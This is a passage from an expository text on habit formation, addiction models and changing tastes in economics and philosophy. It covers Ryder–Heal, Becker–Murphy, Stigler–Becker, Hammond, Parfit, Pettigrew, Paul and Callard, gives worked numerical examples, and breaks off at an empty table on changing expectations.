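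Economists model habits by letting past consumption enter the utility function. *Habit Formation and Risk Preference Dependence* (Selden, 2014) quotes two macroeconomists' summary of the idea, "the more the consumer eats today, the hungrier he wakes up tomorrow," and sets out the simplest version. A person who consumes c₁ now and c₂ later gets utility u(c₁) + u(c₂ − γc₁), where γ is a positive number that measures the strength of the habit. A larger c₁ raises the level against which she measures c₂, so any given c₂ satisfies her less, but she values an additional unit more.

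Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal built the best-known model of this kind in 1973. It covers a whole economy that saves and invests, but a much smaller example can show how habits affect whether someone keeps to a plan.

### Foreseen habits and broken plans

Let satisfaction in each period be ln(c − 0.5h), where c is consumption in that period and h is consumption in the period before. An agent that does not discount can choose plan A, with consumption of 6 and then 12, or plan B, with consumption of 9 and then 8. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them, so the better plan is the one with the larger product of c − 0.5h across the two periods.

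| Consumption just before the plan starts | Plan A (6, 12) | Plan B (9, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 8 × 3.5 = 28 |
| 10 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4 × 3.5 = 14 |

The agent prefers A after a period of low consumption and B after a period of high consumption, because someone used to consuming 10 gets almost no utility from consuming 6.

Now suppose the agent consumed 2 last period and will consume 10 this period, at a wedding it has already paid for. Today it has to choose between plans A and B, which start next period. If it foresees how the wedding will change its tastes, it compares 9 with 14 and chooses B. Next period it makes the same comparison and still wants B. If it instead judges the plans by today's tastes (h = 2), it chooses A, and after the wedding it wishes it had chosen B. The utility function is the same in both cases. Only the forecast of h differs, and people often get such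 forecasts wrong.

The foreseeing agent keeps its plan because, at any later date, all the plans still open to it share the same past. The satisfactions already enjoyed are the same in each plan, so they drop out of the comparison, leaving the same sum the agent was comparing at the start. This argument requires consistent discount weights, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does, but it holds even when tastes depend on history.

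*Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* analyses an agent of this type, which correctly anticipates how its habits will form and carries out its plans. The paper uses habits to explain several anomalies of ordinary discounting, starting with the common difference effect, the violation of stationarity seen earlier in choices between $100 and $110. Similarly, judged today with h = 2, A is better if the plans start at once, but B is better if they start after the wedding.

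### The three equations

Ryder and Heal published their model as *Optimal Growth with Intertemporally Dependent Preferences*. Biswas, in *A Note on Complementarity Over Time*, restates it before attacking one of its definitions. A planner chooses how much an economy consumes at each moment in order to maximise

∫ e^(−δt) · U(c, z) dt, from t = 0 onwards,

subject to

ż = ρ(c − z) and k̇ = f(k) − c − nk.

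A dot over a letter stands for its rate of change. In the first line, c is current consumption and z is the habit stock, a weighted average of past consumption in which older consumption counts for less. The planner discounts at the constant rate δ. (Here δ is a rate, such as 4 per cent a year, and not the per-period factor of the earlier sections.)

In the equation for z, the habit stock moves towards current consumption at speed ρ. If ρ is 0.2 and consumption rises permanently, z closes half the gap in about three and a half years. The equation for k is standard growth theory. Each person uses capital k to produce f(k), and each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Capital per person grows by the output that people do not consume, less the nk needed to equip a growing population.

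The HET Website's *Varying Time Preference* classifies the model under changing time preference, which is misleading because δ is constant. A planner that has inherited a high z may look impatient because it wants a lot of consumption soon, but this comes from its past consumption, not its discounting.

In a steady state nothing moves, so z = c. One might expect a habit-forming economy to settle at a different level of wealth from any other, but it does not. Brito (2020), in *Consumption, savings and asset accumulation*, works with the same preferences and shows that on a constant path a person trades consumption at two dates τ years apart at the rate e^(δτ), just as someone without habits would. An extra unit leaves the same trail of altered satisfactions behind it whenever the person consumes it, so the trail cancels out of the comparison. The planner is content to stay put when capital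 pays exactly this rate, which gives

f′(k\*) = n + δ and c\* = z\* = f(k\*) − nk\*.

Let f(k) be the square root of k, n 1 per cent and δ 4 per cent. Then 1/(2√k) has to equal 0.05, so k\* is 100. The economy produces 10, sets aside 1 to equip newcomers and consumes 9. The calculation uses neither ρ nor U. Habits affect how the economy gets to this point and, in some cases, whether it gets there.

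### Adjacent and distant complementarity

A person who learns in the morning that she is going to a large dinner may eat a heavier breakfast and a lighter lunch, as in an example Biswas attributes to Wan and Brezski. Or she may do the opposite and build up to the dinner with a big lunch. Ryder and Heal wanted a definition that would distinguish the two cases.

Ryder and Heal start from the marginal rate of substitution between two dates, t₁ and t₂, which is the value to the planner of a little more consumption at t₁ divided by the value of a little more at t₂. They then raise consumption slightly at a third date, t₃. Preferences show adjacent complementarity if the ratio moves in favour of the date nearer to t₃, and distant complementarity if it moves in favour of the farther date, as with the heavy breakfast.

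On a constant path one number decides which case holds. Let U_cz be the amount by which a higher habit stock raises the value of an extra unit of consumption, and let U_zz, which is negative, describe how the damage done by a habit gets worse as the habit grows. Define

G = U_cz + [ρ/(2ρ + δ)] · U_zz.

Extra consumption at t₃ changes the value of consumption at other dates. The proportional change varies with G · e^(−(ρ+δ)d) for consumption d years earlier and with G · e^(−ρd) for consumption d years later, so both effects fade with distance. The value of consumption at nearby dates rises most if G is positive (adjacent complementarity) and falls most if G is negative (distant complementarity). *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) reaches the same condition for a single consumer. With utility ln(c − 0.5z), G is positive for any speed of habit adjustment and any discount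 rate.

Biswas's note appeared in 1976, together with a reply from Heal and Ryder. He objects to calling the consumption at two dates "complementary" on the strength of this test, because the verdict depends on a third date. Suppose that G is positive and there is no discounting, so that only the distance in hours matters. Breakfast is at 8 and lunch at 13. A bigger lunch makes breakfast more valuable relative to a supper at 22, which is nine hours from lunch while breakfast is only five. By this comparison breakfast and lunch are complements. Compared with tea at 16, only three hours from lunch, breakfast loses, and the same two meals are substitutes. In general the dividing line for t₃ lies at w·t₁ + (1 − w)·t₂ with w = (ρ + δ)/(2ρ + δ), which is the midpoint when δ is zero. (Biswas gives this line without restriction. It holds for positive G, and for negative G the two sides swap.)

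Biswas also objects that the relation is not symmetric. If a snack is added at 6, a bigger lunch shifts preference from the snack towards breakfast, so breakfast is a complement of lunch. But a bigger breakfast shifts preference from lunch towards the snack, so lunch is a substitute for breakfast. He concludes that the concept is "totally meaningless".

Biswas proposes an older test that needs no third date. Under this test, consumption at two dates is complementary if consuming more at one date raises the value of consuming a little more at the other. The result depends on how one scales utility. Biswas accepts this because, as Strotz had pointed out, anyone who adds up satisfactions over time has already chosen a scale.

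Biswas's criticism of the word is fair, but it doesn't undermine the model. It is odd to call breakfast and lunch complements before supper and substitutes before tea. On a constant path, though, his own test reduces to the sign of U_cz + [ρ/(2ρ + δ)]·U_zz, which is G again. The labels change because "nearer" is a relation among three dates, while G, which governs how the economy behaves, doesn't depend on any particular dates.

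### The route to the steady state

To find the planner's best path, let p be the value to the planner of a little more capital and m the value of a little more habit, which is usually negative. An optimal path satisfies

U_c + ρm = p, ṗ = (δ + n − f′(k))·p and ṁ = (ρ + δ)·m − U_z.

Under the first condition, the planner consumes until the immediate pleasure of one more unit, minus the harm it does by strengthening the habit, equals the value of investing that unit.

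Close to the steady state, each variable's distance from its long-run value is a combination of terms of the form e^(st). Substituting such a term into the equations gives s(δ − s) = x, where x solves

x² + (R + q − g)·x + qR = 0.

Here R = ρ(ρ + δ). The number g = ρ(2ρ + δ)G/|U_cc| reflects the pull of the habit, where |U_cc| measures how fast the pleasure of extra consumption declines. The number q = p|f″(k)|/|U_cc| reflects how fast the return on capital falls as capital accumulates.

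If g is no greater than (√R − √q)², both solutions for x are negative real numbers, and each gives one negative value of s. Every variable then differs from its long-run value by a sum of two shrinking terms, so it can pass that value at most once. If g is somewhat greater, s is a complex number, and the variables approach the steady state in waves. Since (√R − √q)² is never negative, waves require a positive g, which means adjacent complementarity. With distant complementarity, the economy never oscillates on its way to the steady state.

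Even without waves, consumption can overshoot. The economy above has k\* = 100, c\* = 9, ρ = 0.2 and utility ln(c − 0.5z). Its g is 0.034, just under the limit of about 0.037. If it starts with capital at k\* but has been consuming more than it can sustain, so that its habit stock is 10, its approximate path is as follows.

| Year | Consumption | Habit stock | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.37 | 10.00 | 100.0 |
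| 10 | 9.00 | 9.22 | 98.0 |
| 20 | 8.89 | 8.96 | 97.8 |
| 40 | 8.90 | 8.89 | 98.5 |
| 80 | 8.97 | 8.96 | 99.6 |

The planner lowers consumption gradually, which uses up some capital. After ten years consumption is back at its long-run level of 9, but it must then fall below 9 for a while so that the economy can rebuild its capital. With distant complementarity, the planner would instead start consumption below 9, accumulate capital and spend it later.

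Waves arise when habit affects tastes more strongly, and raising the coefficient on z from 0.5 to 0.7 is enough to produce them. During the lean years z falls below 9, and people who have grown used to little want little, so the economy goes on saving after capital has returned to 100. But the resulting wave takes about 400 years, and in half that time the deviations become more than 4,000 times smaller, so nobody would observe the second swing. More generally, if U is concave, meaning that it has diminishing returns in c and z together, and the planner barely discounts, each half-wave must be at least 23 times smaller than the one before, so the waves are mostly a single overshoot.

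Fluctuations that never die out need a stronger pull, with g greater than R + q. A utility function that depends on c − γz cannot supply it as long as γ is below 1, because g is then always smaller than R. They are easy to produce, however, when consumption comes in whole doses. Recall Schwarz's man who likes wine but not on two days running. Give a glass the value 3 after a dry day and −1 after a day with wine, and let a day without wine count as 0. Whatever his discount factor, his best plan is to drink every other day for ever, and he keeps to it. (Here neighbouring days are substitutes. The link between waves and adjacent complementarity belongs to the smooth model, where consumption can vary by any amount at any moment.)

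### Habits without foresight

Ryder and Heal's planner knows how today's consumption will change tomorrow's tastes. The consumers in Pollak's earlier paper, *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970), have habits but choose in each period as though it were the only one.

A man has 12 to spend each period on two goods that each cost 1 per unit. He gets utility ln(c − 0.5h) from c units of a habit-forming good, where h is the amount of it he bought last period, and ln(y) from y units of the other good. He maximises the sum for the current period only, so he buys c = 6 + h/4. If he starts with no habit, he buys 6 units of the habit-forming good, then 7.5, then about 7.9, and approaches 8.

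Each step looks like an improvement when he takes it. With a habit of 6, staying at 6 gives him a product of 3 × 6 = 18, while moving up to 7.5 gives him 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. But one period later the best he can get is 17, and in the long run he gets 4 × 4 = 16. A man who looked ahead and did not discount the future would settle at 6 units of each good and continue to get 18.

Economists have asked whether a fixed "long-run utility function" could explain where such people end up. In this example, the function 2·ln(c) + ln(y) does. A man who maximised it would buy 8 and 4 immediately, and he would respond to changes in prices and income exactly as the habitual man does after his habits have adjusted. The function describes the habitual man's eventual purchases but is not a guide to his welfare, because it ranks (8, 4) above (6, 6) even though he would be better off living with (6, 6). Such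 a function may not exist in other cases. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker made a conjecture in 1971 about when one exists, and Pollak gave a counterexample to it in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*.

Habits change the short-sighted man's tastes permanently, but he still ends up buying 8 whatever his initial habit. If his habit begins at 12, he buys 9, then 8.25, and his purchases continue to fall toward 8.

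### Addiction and the starting point

In Becker and Murphy's model the starting point can matter permanently. They set out to show that even strong addictions are compatible with forward-looking choice and stable preferences, and they count as addictive not only alcohol and cocaine but also work, music and religion, for some people. (Whether a stable utility function lies behind every change of taste is a larger question.)

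Their consumer buys an ordinary good and a potentially addictive one, and has a stock of "consumption capital" that works like the habit stock. It grows with consumption of the addictive good and wears off at a constant rate. She knows all this, and for a harmful good she adds the future damage to the price. If a drink costs 5 and will later do harm worth 3, she buys it only when it is worth at least 8 to her now. They call her potentially addicted if consuming more today leads her to consume more in future, which happens exactly when there is adjacent complementarity.

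Discounting enters through G, where the term that restrains the consumer has the factor ρ/(2ρ + δ). This factor shrinks as δ grows, so people who care little about the future are more easily addicted to harmful things. For the short-sighted consumer, who gives the future no weight, the restraint vanishes, and any good can be addictive if past consumption makes her want more of it.

Becker and Murphy take the interest rate as given, since one person's saving does not affect it, and in their main case they assume that it equals her discount rate. In the terms used above, q is then zero and x = g − R. If g is below R, she returns to her steady state after any disturbance. If g is above R, she moves further away from it. Starting slightly above the steady state, she consumes more, which builds up the stock and makes her consume more still, while starting slightly below it, she drifts towards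 abstention.

The range of g that produces this instability depends on her patience. Becker and Murphy assume that utility is concave, which keeps g below R + δ²/4 and rules out waves, so the instability occurs only when g is between R and R + δ²/4. With ρ = 0.2, that range is 0.0480 to 0.0484 at a discount rate (δ) of 4 per cent, and 0.08 to 0.09 at 20 per cent. It shrinks to nothing as δ falls to zero, so a very patient person can be addicted in their sense but will not have a tipping point of this kind.

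If the pull of the habit weakens as the stock grows, she can have two steady states, an unstable one at a low level of consumption and a stable one at a high level. The low one is a threshold. If two people have the same tastes, income and prices, but one starts just above the threshold and the other just below it, the first becomes a heavy user and the second an abstainer. Their outcomes are path dependent, and both people foresee them. Becker and Murphy point to cigarettes and cocaine, which people tend to use either heavily or hardly at all. They suggest that alcohol consumption is more evenly spread because many people do not find alcohol addictive.

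A temporary event can have lasting effects for the same reason. Becker and Murphy discuss divorce and unemployment, which raise tension and so increase demand for some addictive goods. If a bad year pushes someone past the threshold, she remains past it when the year ends. The effect of a temporary price cut likewise wears off near a stable steady state but grows near an unstable one. The model also implies that people with strong addictions quit abruptly if they quit at all.

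Habits alone don't imply any of this. Brito examines a common specification in which utility depends on consumption divided by a power of the habit stock. Consumption is complementary over time for all the usual values of its parameters, but the complementarity never becomes strong enough to make the steady state unstable. With utility of the form u(c − γz), g exceeds R only if γ is greater than 1, in which case a person who consumed the same amount every year would always fall short of her own habit.

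### How strong habits are

Most tests of habit models assume a particular utility function, so when a test fails it is hard to tell whether the habit hypothesis or the assumed function is wrong. Crawford instead tests whether any well-behaved utility function with habits could have produced a household's purchases. He splits the market price of a habit-forming good into what the buyer would pay to enjoy it today and what she would pay to have consumed it in the past. For a harmful habit, the second amount is negative. If a packet of cigarettes costs 3 and will reduce next quarter's enjoyment by an amount worth 1, the smoker must value smoking it today at 4. The econometrician cannot observe these amounts, but a computer can search for values that fit all of the household's purchases.

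Crawford applied the test to a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997 that followed households for up to eight quarters. He tested each of the 2,388 households that bought tobacco separately, allowing for tobacco habits that last one quarter. He compared the result with two models without habits. In the first, households simply spend each quarter's budget sensibly. In the second, the life-cycle model, they also spread their spending over time according to a discounted sum. He also calculated how often random purchases would fail each test.

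| Model | Households that fit | Random purchases that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Each quarter on its own | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Life-cycle, with a one-quarter tobacco habit | 24.4% | 24.6% |

The rise from 4.6 to 24.4 per cent, which Crawford presents as a considerable improvement, is only weak evidence for the habit model, as the right-hand column, calculated from his figures, shows. Adding a habit makes the model easier to satisfy, and random behaviour passes at the same rate as the behaviour of real households. On these numbers, the test gives no reason to think that smokers follow the one-quarter habit model, but it also gives little support to either rival.

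Crawford is more positive about the households that failed. The prices and interest rates in the data are national averages, and nobody pays exactly the average. For half of these households, an interest rate within half a percentage point of the published one would have made their purchases fit the model. That would be strong evidence for the model if random purchases needed much larger corrections. Among the households that did fit, last quarter's tobacco typically had about as large an effect as this quarter's (the median ratio was 1.03). Their choices gave almost no information about their patience, because nearly every discount factor Crawford tried fit most of these households.

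Far more studies estimate the strength of habits in people's consumption as a whole, usually as a coefficient like γ. Macroeconomists have a reason to want this coefficient to be large, because without habits their models predict that spending will jump as soon as people learn of a permanent rise in income, while actual spending adjusts slowly. *Habit formation in consumption* (Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2017) collects 597 estimates from 81 published studies and finds a mean of 0.4. Studies using data on whole economies average 0.6, and those using data on individuals or households average 0.1. The gap is still 0.5 after controlling for 30 features of the studies. An earlier version (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015) covered 567 estimates and found no sign of publication bias, so selective reporting of large estimates is unlikely to explain the average.

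This gap changes the result in the wedding example. A coefficient of 0.4 still reverses the choice: after a period of 10, plan B beats A by 22 to 19.2. With 0.1, A stays ahead by 57 to 56.8, so even the agent that ignores its changing tastes has no reason to regret its choice. If the household studies are right, ordinary spending habits are too weak to upset many plans.

Part of the macroeconomic figure may come from how the data are aggregated. Crawford notes that adding up purchases over longer periods smooths them, and smooth spending looks a lot like habit. Havranek and colleagues find stronger habits in studies that use less frequent data, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Even the average of 0.6 is well below 1, the value above which a habit in u(c − γz) could make a steady state unstable. The estimates therefore suggest that habits slow the adjustment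 of a person's overall spending but do not change the level at which it settles. Thresholds like those in Becker and Murphy's model are more plausible for single goods such as tobacco, which these averages do not measure.

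## Changes in what an agent values

In the habit models, a smoker's craving grows while her utility function stays the same. An economist could treat any change of taste this way, even Blandine's loss of interest in playing in a band. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating all widespread or persistent behaviour this way. Their title is the old maxim that there is no arguing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that a discussion has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker instead read it as saying that there is nothing to argue about because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same to everyone.

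### Stable tastes and changing prices

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine goods such as concerts or heroin with time and skill to produce the things they want for their own sake, such as music appreciation or euphoria. Only these products enter the utility function. Each has a "shadow price", which is the value of the goods and time the person needs to produce one more unit.

Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answer that listening builds skill at appreciating music. Suppose a listener values her time at 10 an hour, and an hour gives her one unit of appreciation at first and two units after some years of practice. The price of a unit falls from 10 to 5, so she consumes more of it although her tastes have not changed. Whether she also spends more time on music depends on how strongly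 she responds to the price. If she wants three times as much appreciation, her hours rise by half, but if she wants only one and a half times as much, they fall by a quarter.

Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. If a dose that once gave one unit of euphoria now gives half a unit, the price of euphoria doubles. A user who responds weakly to price might cut back from 10 units to 8, but would now need 16 doses instead of 10. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes the growing use, whereas most people assume that addiction causes the insensitivity. A tax on a harmfully addictive good should therefore mostly take money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should mostly reduce its use.

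They extend the method to other apparent changes of taste. Advertising changes what buyers believe a product will do for them, which changes its effective price. Fashionable clothes produce social distinction, which is scarce, so people have to keep up when others gain it. Old people keep to old customs because they have few years left to benefit from the effort of learning new ones.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody could prove the thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by whether it predicts more than the assumption of changing tastes does. They also remark that applying the thesis consistently would mean setting the discount rate to zero. Becker didn't hold to that in his later paper with Murphy, where the discount rate helps determine who becomes addicted.

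### A function that fits everything

It is easy to construct a fixed preference that fits any behaviour. A function can give the value 1 to the complete history of what a person has done and 0 to every other history. This function never changes, and it fits Blandine's life perfectly. But a function that fits the opposite life would have been just as easy to write, so this one cannot be used to predict what she will do next.

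The music example is better than this because evidence could count against it, for instance if a music lover's hours kept growing although she hardly responded to the price. But nobody can observe a stock of "euphoric capital", and a theorist who is free to choose how the stock grows can fit almost any pattern of use. Stigler and Becker complain that unstable tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom", but their own hidden stocks offer nearly as many unless the theorist restricts them before looking at the data.

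An agent with an ordinary, fixed utility function can also make the same choices as one whose tastes really change. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) gives an example in which a person divides her wealth over three periods. Suppose she has 120 to spend and every price is 1. In the first period she maximises c₁^0.5 · c₂^0.3 · c₃^0.2, so she consumes 60 and plans to consume 36 and then 24. In the second period her tastes have changed and she maximises c₂^0.5 · c₃^0.5, so she consumes 30 in that period and 30 in the third. A person who maximised c₁^0.5 · c₂^0.25 · c₃^0.25 throughout would buy the same amounts as her at any prices and any level of wealth.

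A sophisticated version of the changing person also buys 60, 30 and 30. She foresees the revision, but with these functions it doesn't alter how much she wants to spend in the first period. An observer therefore can't tell from her purchases whether her tastes changed or whether she foresaw the change. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which the naive and sophisticated plans agree and a utility function without taste change represents them both.

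The example depends on a special feature of these functions, that the share of wealth spent in each period never varies with prices. *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) shows that, in general, choices from several different budgets can contradict the naive model or the sophisticated one. Asking people to choose between sets of options also helps, because in the first period the sophisticated person would pay to lock in 36 and 24, while the person with fixed tastes would pay nothing to do so. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) work out which preferences over such decision problems identify Strotz's sophisticated planner.

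### Hammond's potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond published a case in which even the outcomes fit no single ranking. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* presents it as a decision tree with two choice points. At the first, a man decides whether to try an addictive drug. If he doesn't, the outcome is c, a life without the drug. If he does, he reaches the second point, where he can stop while the drug is still harmless (outcome a) or go on and ruin his health (outcome b).

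At the first point he prefers a to c and c to b, so he would most like to enjoy the drug and stop in time. By the second point he is addicted and prefers b to a.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Take the drug, planning to stop | Go on | b |
| Sophisticated | Decline | Never arises | c |
| Precommitting | Take the drug, having arranged for someone to cut off the supply | Has to stop | a, less the cost of the arrangement |
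| Resolute | Take the drug, resolving to stop | Stop, against his preference at the time | a |

The naive man gets the outcome he liked least at the start. The sophisticated man sees that he can't get a, compares b with c, and declines. The precommitting man is also sophisticated, but he can commit himself to a in advance, and does so only if he still prefers a to c after taking the drawbacks of committing into account. Milder commitment devices are common. Schelling, in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, mentions the Christmas saving plans with which banks commit people to weekly deposits until November.

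The idea of the resolute man comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that a person can adopt a plan and then treat his first evaluation as final. Such a person would not need to restrain himself in advance. This is least believable for an addict, whose resolutions tend to fail.

No ranking of a, b and c explains the naive man's behaviour. He ends at b when all three outcomes are possible, so the ranking would have to place b at least as high as c. But if one dose of the drug addicted him for life, which rules out a, he would choose between b and c from the beginning. He would choose c, so the ranking would also have to place c strictly above b.

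The sophisticated man has the same problem. He ends at c when all three outcomes are possible, but he would choose a over c if the drug could never addict anyone. Hammond calls such agents incoherent. In the abstract reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he states that, under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choice fit a preference relation only when they coincide.

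Incoherence in this sense need not be a fault. The sophisticated man turns down *a* because he cannot get it, just as a person might sensibly refuse a bet he knows he would lose. But the proof does show that he differs from Stigler and Becker's heroin user. A user who has a fixed function over histories and foresees his cravings compares *a* with *b* in the same way at both points. He may take the drug and keep taking it, or never start, but he will not plan to stop and then fail to, or pay to have his supply cut off. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, and two conflicting functions explain this much more easily than a single fixed one.

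### Long-run preferences built from short-run ones

Even if tastes change from one period to the next, the changes may be regular enough to yield a stable long-run ranking. In *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971), von Weizsäcker assumes that tastes depend on what the person consumed in the previous period. He ranks y above x in the long run if a series of steps leads from x to y and each step is an improvement by the tastes the person has when taking it.

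Pollak's short-sighted consumer goes from 6 units to 8 in this way and ends up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of situation a dynamic choice problem, because each choice seems sensible but the series as a whole serves the person badly.

In some cases the steps lead nowhere in particular. Hammond found the exact condition, using what he called conservative choice, in which a person keeps the present option unless another is strictly better by present tastes. He proved that the long-run ranking is free of cycles if and only if conservative choice from every finite set of options eventually settles. The reason is simple:

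1. Suppose the ranking has no cycles. Each move goes to an option that ranks above the last one, so the person never returns to an option already left. A finite set runs out of new options, and the moves stop.
2. Suppose the ranking has a cycle: after a month of chess a woman prefers running, after a month of running she prefers painting, and after a month of painting she prefers chess. Offered these three, she always wants to move, and her choices never settle.

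A person can lack a long-run preference without being inconsistent or short-sighted. Schwarz's example is a wine drinker who plans to drink every other day and does, which is the shortest possible cycle.

Whether a consumer's choices settle can depend on income. In *Rational Choice and Erratic Behaviour* (1981), Jess Benhabib and Richard Day studied a short-sighted consumer of two goods whose taste for the first good weakens after a period of consuming too much or too little of it. Suppose both prices are 1 and the share of income spent on the first good is 0.02 times the product of the amounts of the two goods consumed in the previous period. With an income of 10, the share settles at a half. With an income of 13, it eventually alternates between about 46 and 84 per cent. With an income of 14, it varies with no visible pattern, even though the rule stays the same.

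Hammond also considered tastes that fluctuate without any trend, such as wanting different food on weekdays and at weekends. If the person foresees the fluctuations and prices stay constant, total discounted purchases maximise one fixed utility function. If the fluctuations are unforeseen, average purchases generally fit a fixed function only if an extra unit of income adds the same amount to spending on each good, whatever the person's income or current tastes, and few people are likely to spend so regularly.

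### Acting on present values

Blandine could not use a ranking that describes her choices to decide whether to join the band or study physics. Stigler and Becker, however, conclude that if a heroin user foresaw the harm accurately and took the drug anyway, preventing him would make him worse off. That follows if he has one utility function, but Hammond's addict has two rankings, so the conclusion depends on which one is used to judge his welfare.

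The simplest rule is to act on the values one has at the time. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case that challenges this rule. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

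The rule supports the young man when he signs, and the middle-aged man when he asks. It leaves his wife to decide between them.

Parfit's argument nevertheless makes the rule hard to dismiss. Many people think it rational to give equal weight to every part of one's own life without giving the same weight to other people's lives. But if a desire can give me no reason to act because it is not *mine*, Parfit asks, why can't the same be true of a desire that is not mine *now*? Someone who objects that the nobleman should respect his future desires has to explain why a difference in time matters less than a difference between persons.

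One objection is that the nobleman silences a later self who may know better. By middle age he may have seen peasants on neighbouring estates lose their new land to moneylenders within a year. The rule can allow for this, because present values can be conditional. The young man can want his older self to decide if he has since learned something about land reform, and want his wife to refuse if he has only grown fond of his comforts. A legal document would have trouble telling these cases apart, but a wife who has lived with him might be able to. However, the rule gives no grounds for objecting to a young man who cares so little about his later opinions that he would bind himself whatever he might learn.

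### Averaging over past and future selves

Pettigrew treats the problem as a group decision by a person's past, present and future selves. Each self scores the options, and the person chooses by a weighted average of the scores. Here are invented numbers for Blandine. The future score for each option comes from the self she would become by choosing it.

| Self | Weight | Band | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
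| Past | 0.2 | 90 | 20 |
| Present | 0.5 | 10 | 80 |
| Future | 0.3 | 70 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 44 | 71 |

Physics wins easily. If the future self's weight stays at 0.3, the past self's weight must be about 0.4 before the band wins. A person who set the weights by the number of years could well favor the band, because Blandine wanted to be in a band for years and has wanted to be a physicist for much less time.

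Averaging the scores avoids overruling a preference that all the selves share, which some other ways of combining them do not. Suppose a person instead judges each outcome by the score of whichever self likes it least. She can choose an outcome that two selves each score at 40, or toss a coin between two outcomes, each of which one self scores at 100 and the other at 0. Each self would score 100 on one side of the coin and 0 on the other, an average of 50, so both prefer the toss. But she scores both of its possible outcomes at 0, so she chooses the 40. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved for groups of people implies that, under the usual assumptions about risk, only a weighted sum is sure to avoid overruling a preference that all the members share.

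The scores are a weaker point, because the unit of each self's scale is arbitrary. Tripling the past Blandine's scores to 270 and 60 changes none of her own choices, but the band then totals 80 and physics 79. The method therefore needs a common scale. Blandine might set one by measuring the other scores against an experience whose value to her has hardly changed, such as a week without toothache. This is easier within one life than between strangers, though a person whose values have changed thoroughly may find few such experiences.

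It is also unclear why past selves should have any say at all. Parfit imagines someone who, when young, most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He no longer wants this, and it seems absurd that he should start writing poetry out of deference to his younger self. One answer is that past selves sometimes give things up for later ones. If Blandine spent her youth practising the guitar when she could have been out with friends, she may now owe her younger self something, as people who accept a sacrifice owe something to whoever made it. This is a reason to give past selves some weight in some cases, but it gives the would-be poet little reason to write if he never gave anything up.

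### Choosing what one cannot yet appreciate

To complete her table, Blandine has to fill in the row for her future self. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can do this for some of life's largest choices. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. A person can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and having it also changes what she cares about. Before the choice, she cannot put a value on the life she would lead, so she cannot compare it with her present one as decision theory requires.

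Pettigrew replies that this is ordinary uncertainty, which people act under all the time. A woman unsure how she would value parenthood can ask people like her how they value it. If 70 per cent of them score it at 60 and the rest at −20, its expected score is 36, which she can compare with her score for staying childless.

Paul distrusts the vampires' testimony. They all recommend becoming a vampire, but they have vampires' values, and a person who is disgusted by blood may not care what she would say after the bite. This objection seems right, but it leaves open Pettigrew's original question of how much the values of a possible future self should count. The vampires may accurately describe how their new lives seem to them without settling that question. Paul suggests that people can choose for the sake of discovery, by deciding whether they want to find out who they would become. This suits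 a prospective parent better than Hammond's potential addict, who already knows enough about addiction to refuse it.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues against the view that people leap from one set of values to another. Most people who come to love music do so slowly and partly on purpose. A student in a music appreciation class may get herself through a symphony by promising herself chocolate at the end. She knows that this is a poor reason for listening, and that people who love music have a better one that she cannot yet fully grasp. Callard calls such double reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person is still learning to see. The student judges herself by the standard of the listener she is trying to become, so she can rationally regard her present taste as defective.

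Marshall thought his music lover's taste grew, Stigler and Becker thought she got better at producing something she had always wanted, and Callard thinks she found out that music was worth wanting. Only Callard's account treats the change itself as an achievement of reason, since a mere change of taste is neither correct nor mistaken, and she learns nothing about the worth of music from a fall in price.

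But a recruit to a cruel sect may also begin with poor reasons, trust the older members, and come to see what he takes to be a value. From the inside, his progress can look just like the student's. Callard can answer that people also make mistakes when learning facts, yet nobody concludes that learning facts is impossible. The comparison holds only if a learner can be right or wrong about values, whatever he ends up believing. The nobleman's wife needs the same assumption to ask whether her husband has outgrown a youthful error or been corrupted by his estates, since his younger and older selves are each sure that the other is wrong.

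## Changing expectations

If the woman choosing between piano lessons and the beach books the beach because she hears that the teacher is bad, only her beliefs have changed. She has broken a plan only if she had planned to take lessons regardless of what she heard about the teacher.

### Why learning leaves a plan intact

Suppose in January she thinks the teacher is good with probability 0.7. Lessons are worth 10 to her with a good teacher and nothing with a bad one, and the beach is worth 6. If she had to book in January, she would choose the lessons, which are worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. But in May a friend who judges teachers correctly 80 per cent of the time will tell her whether this one is good, so she can make one plan for a good report and another for a bad one.

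| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
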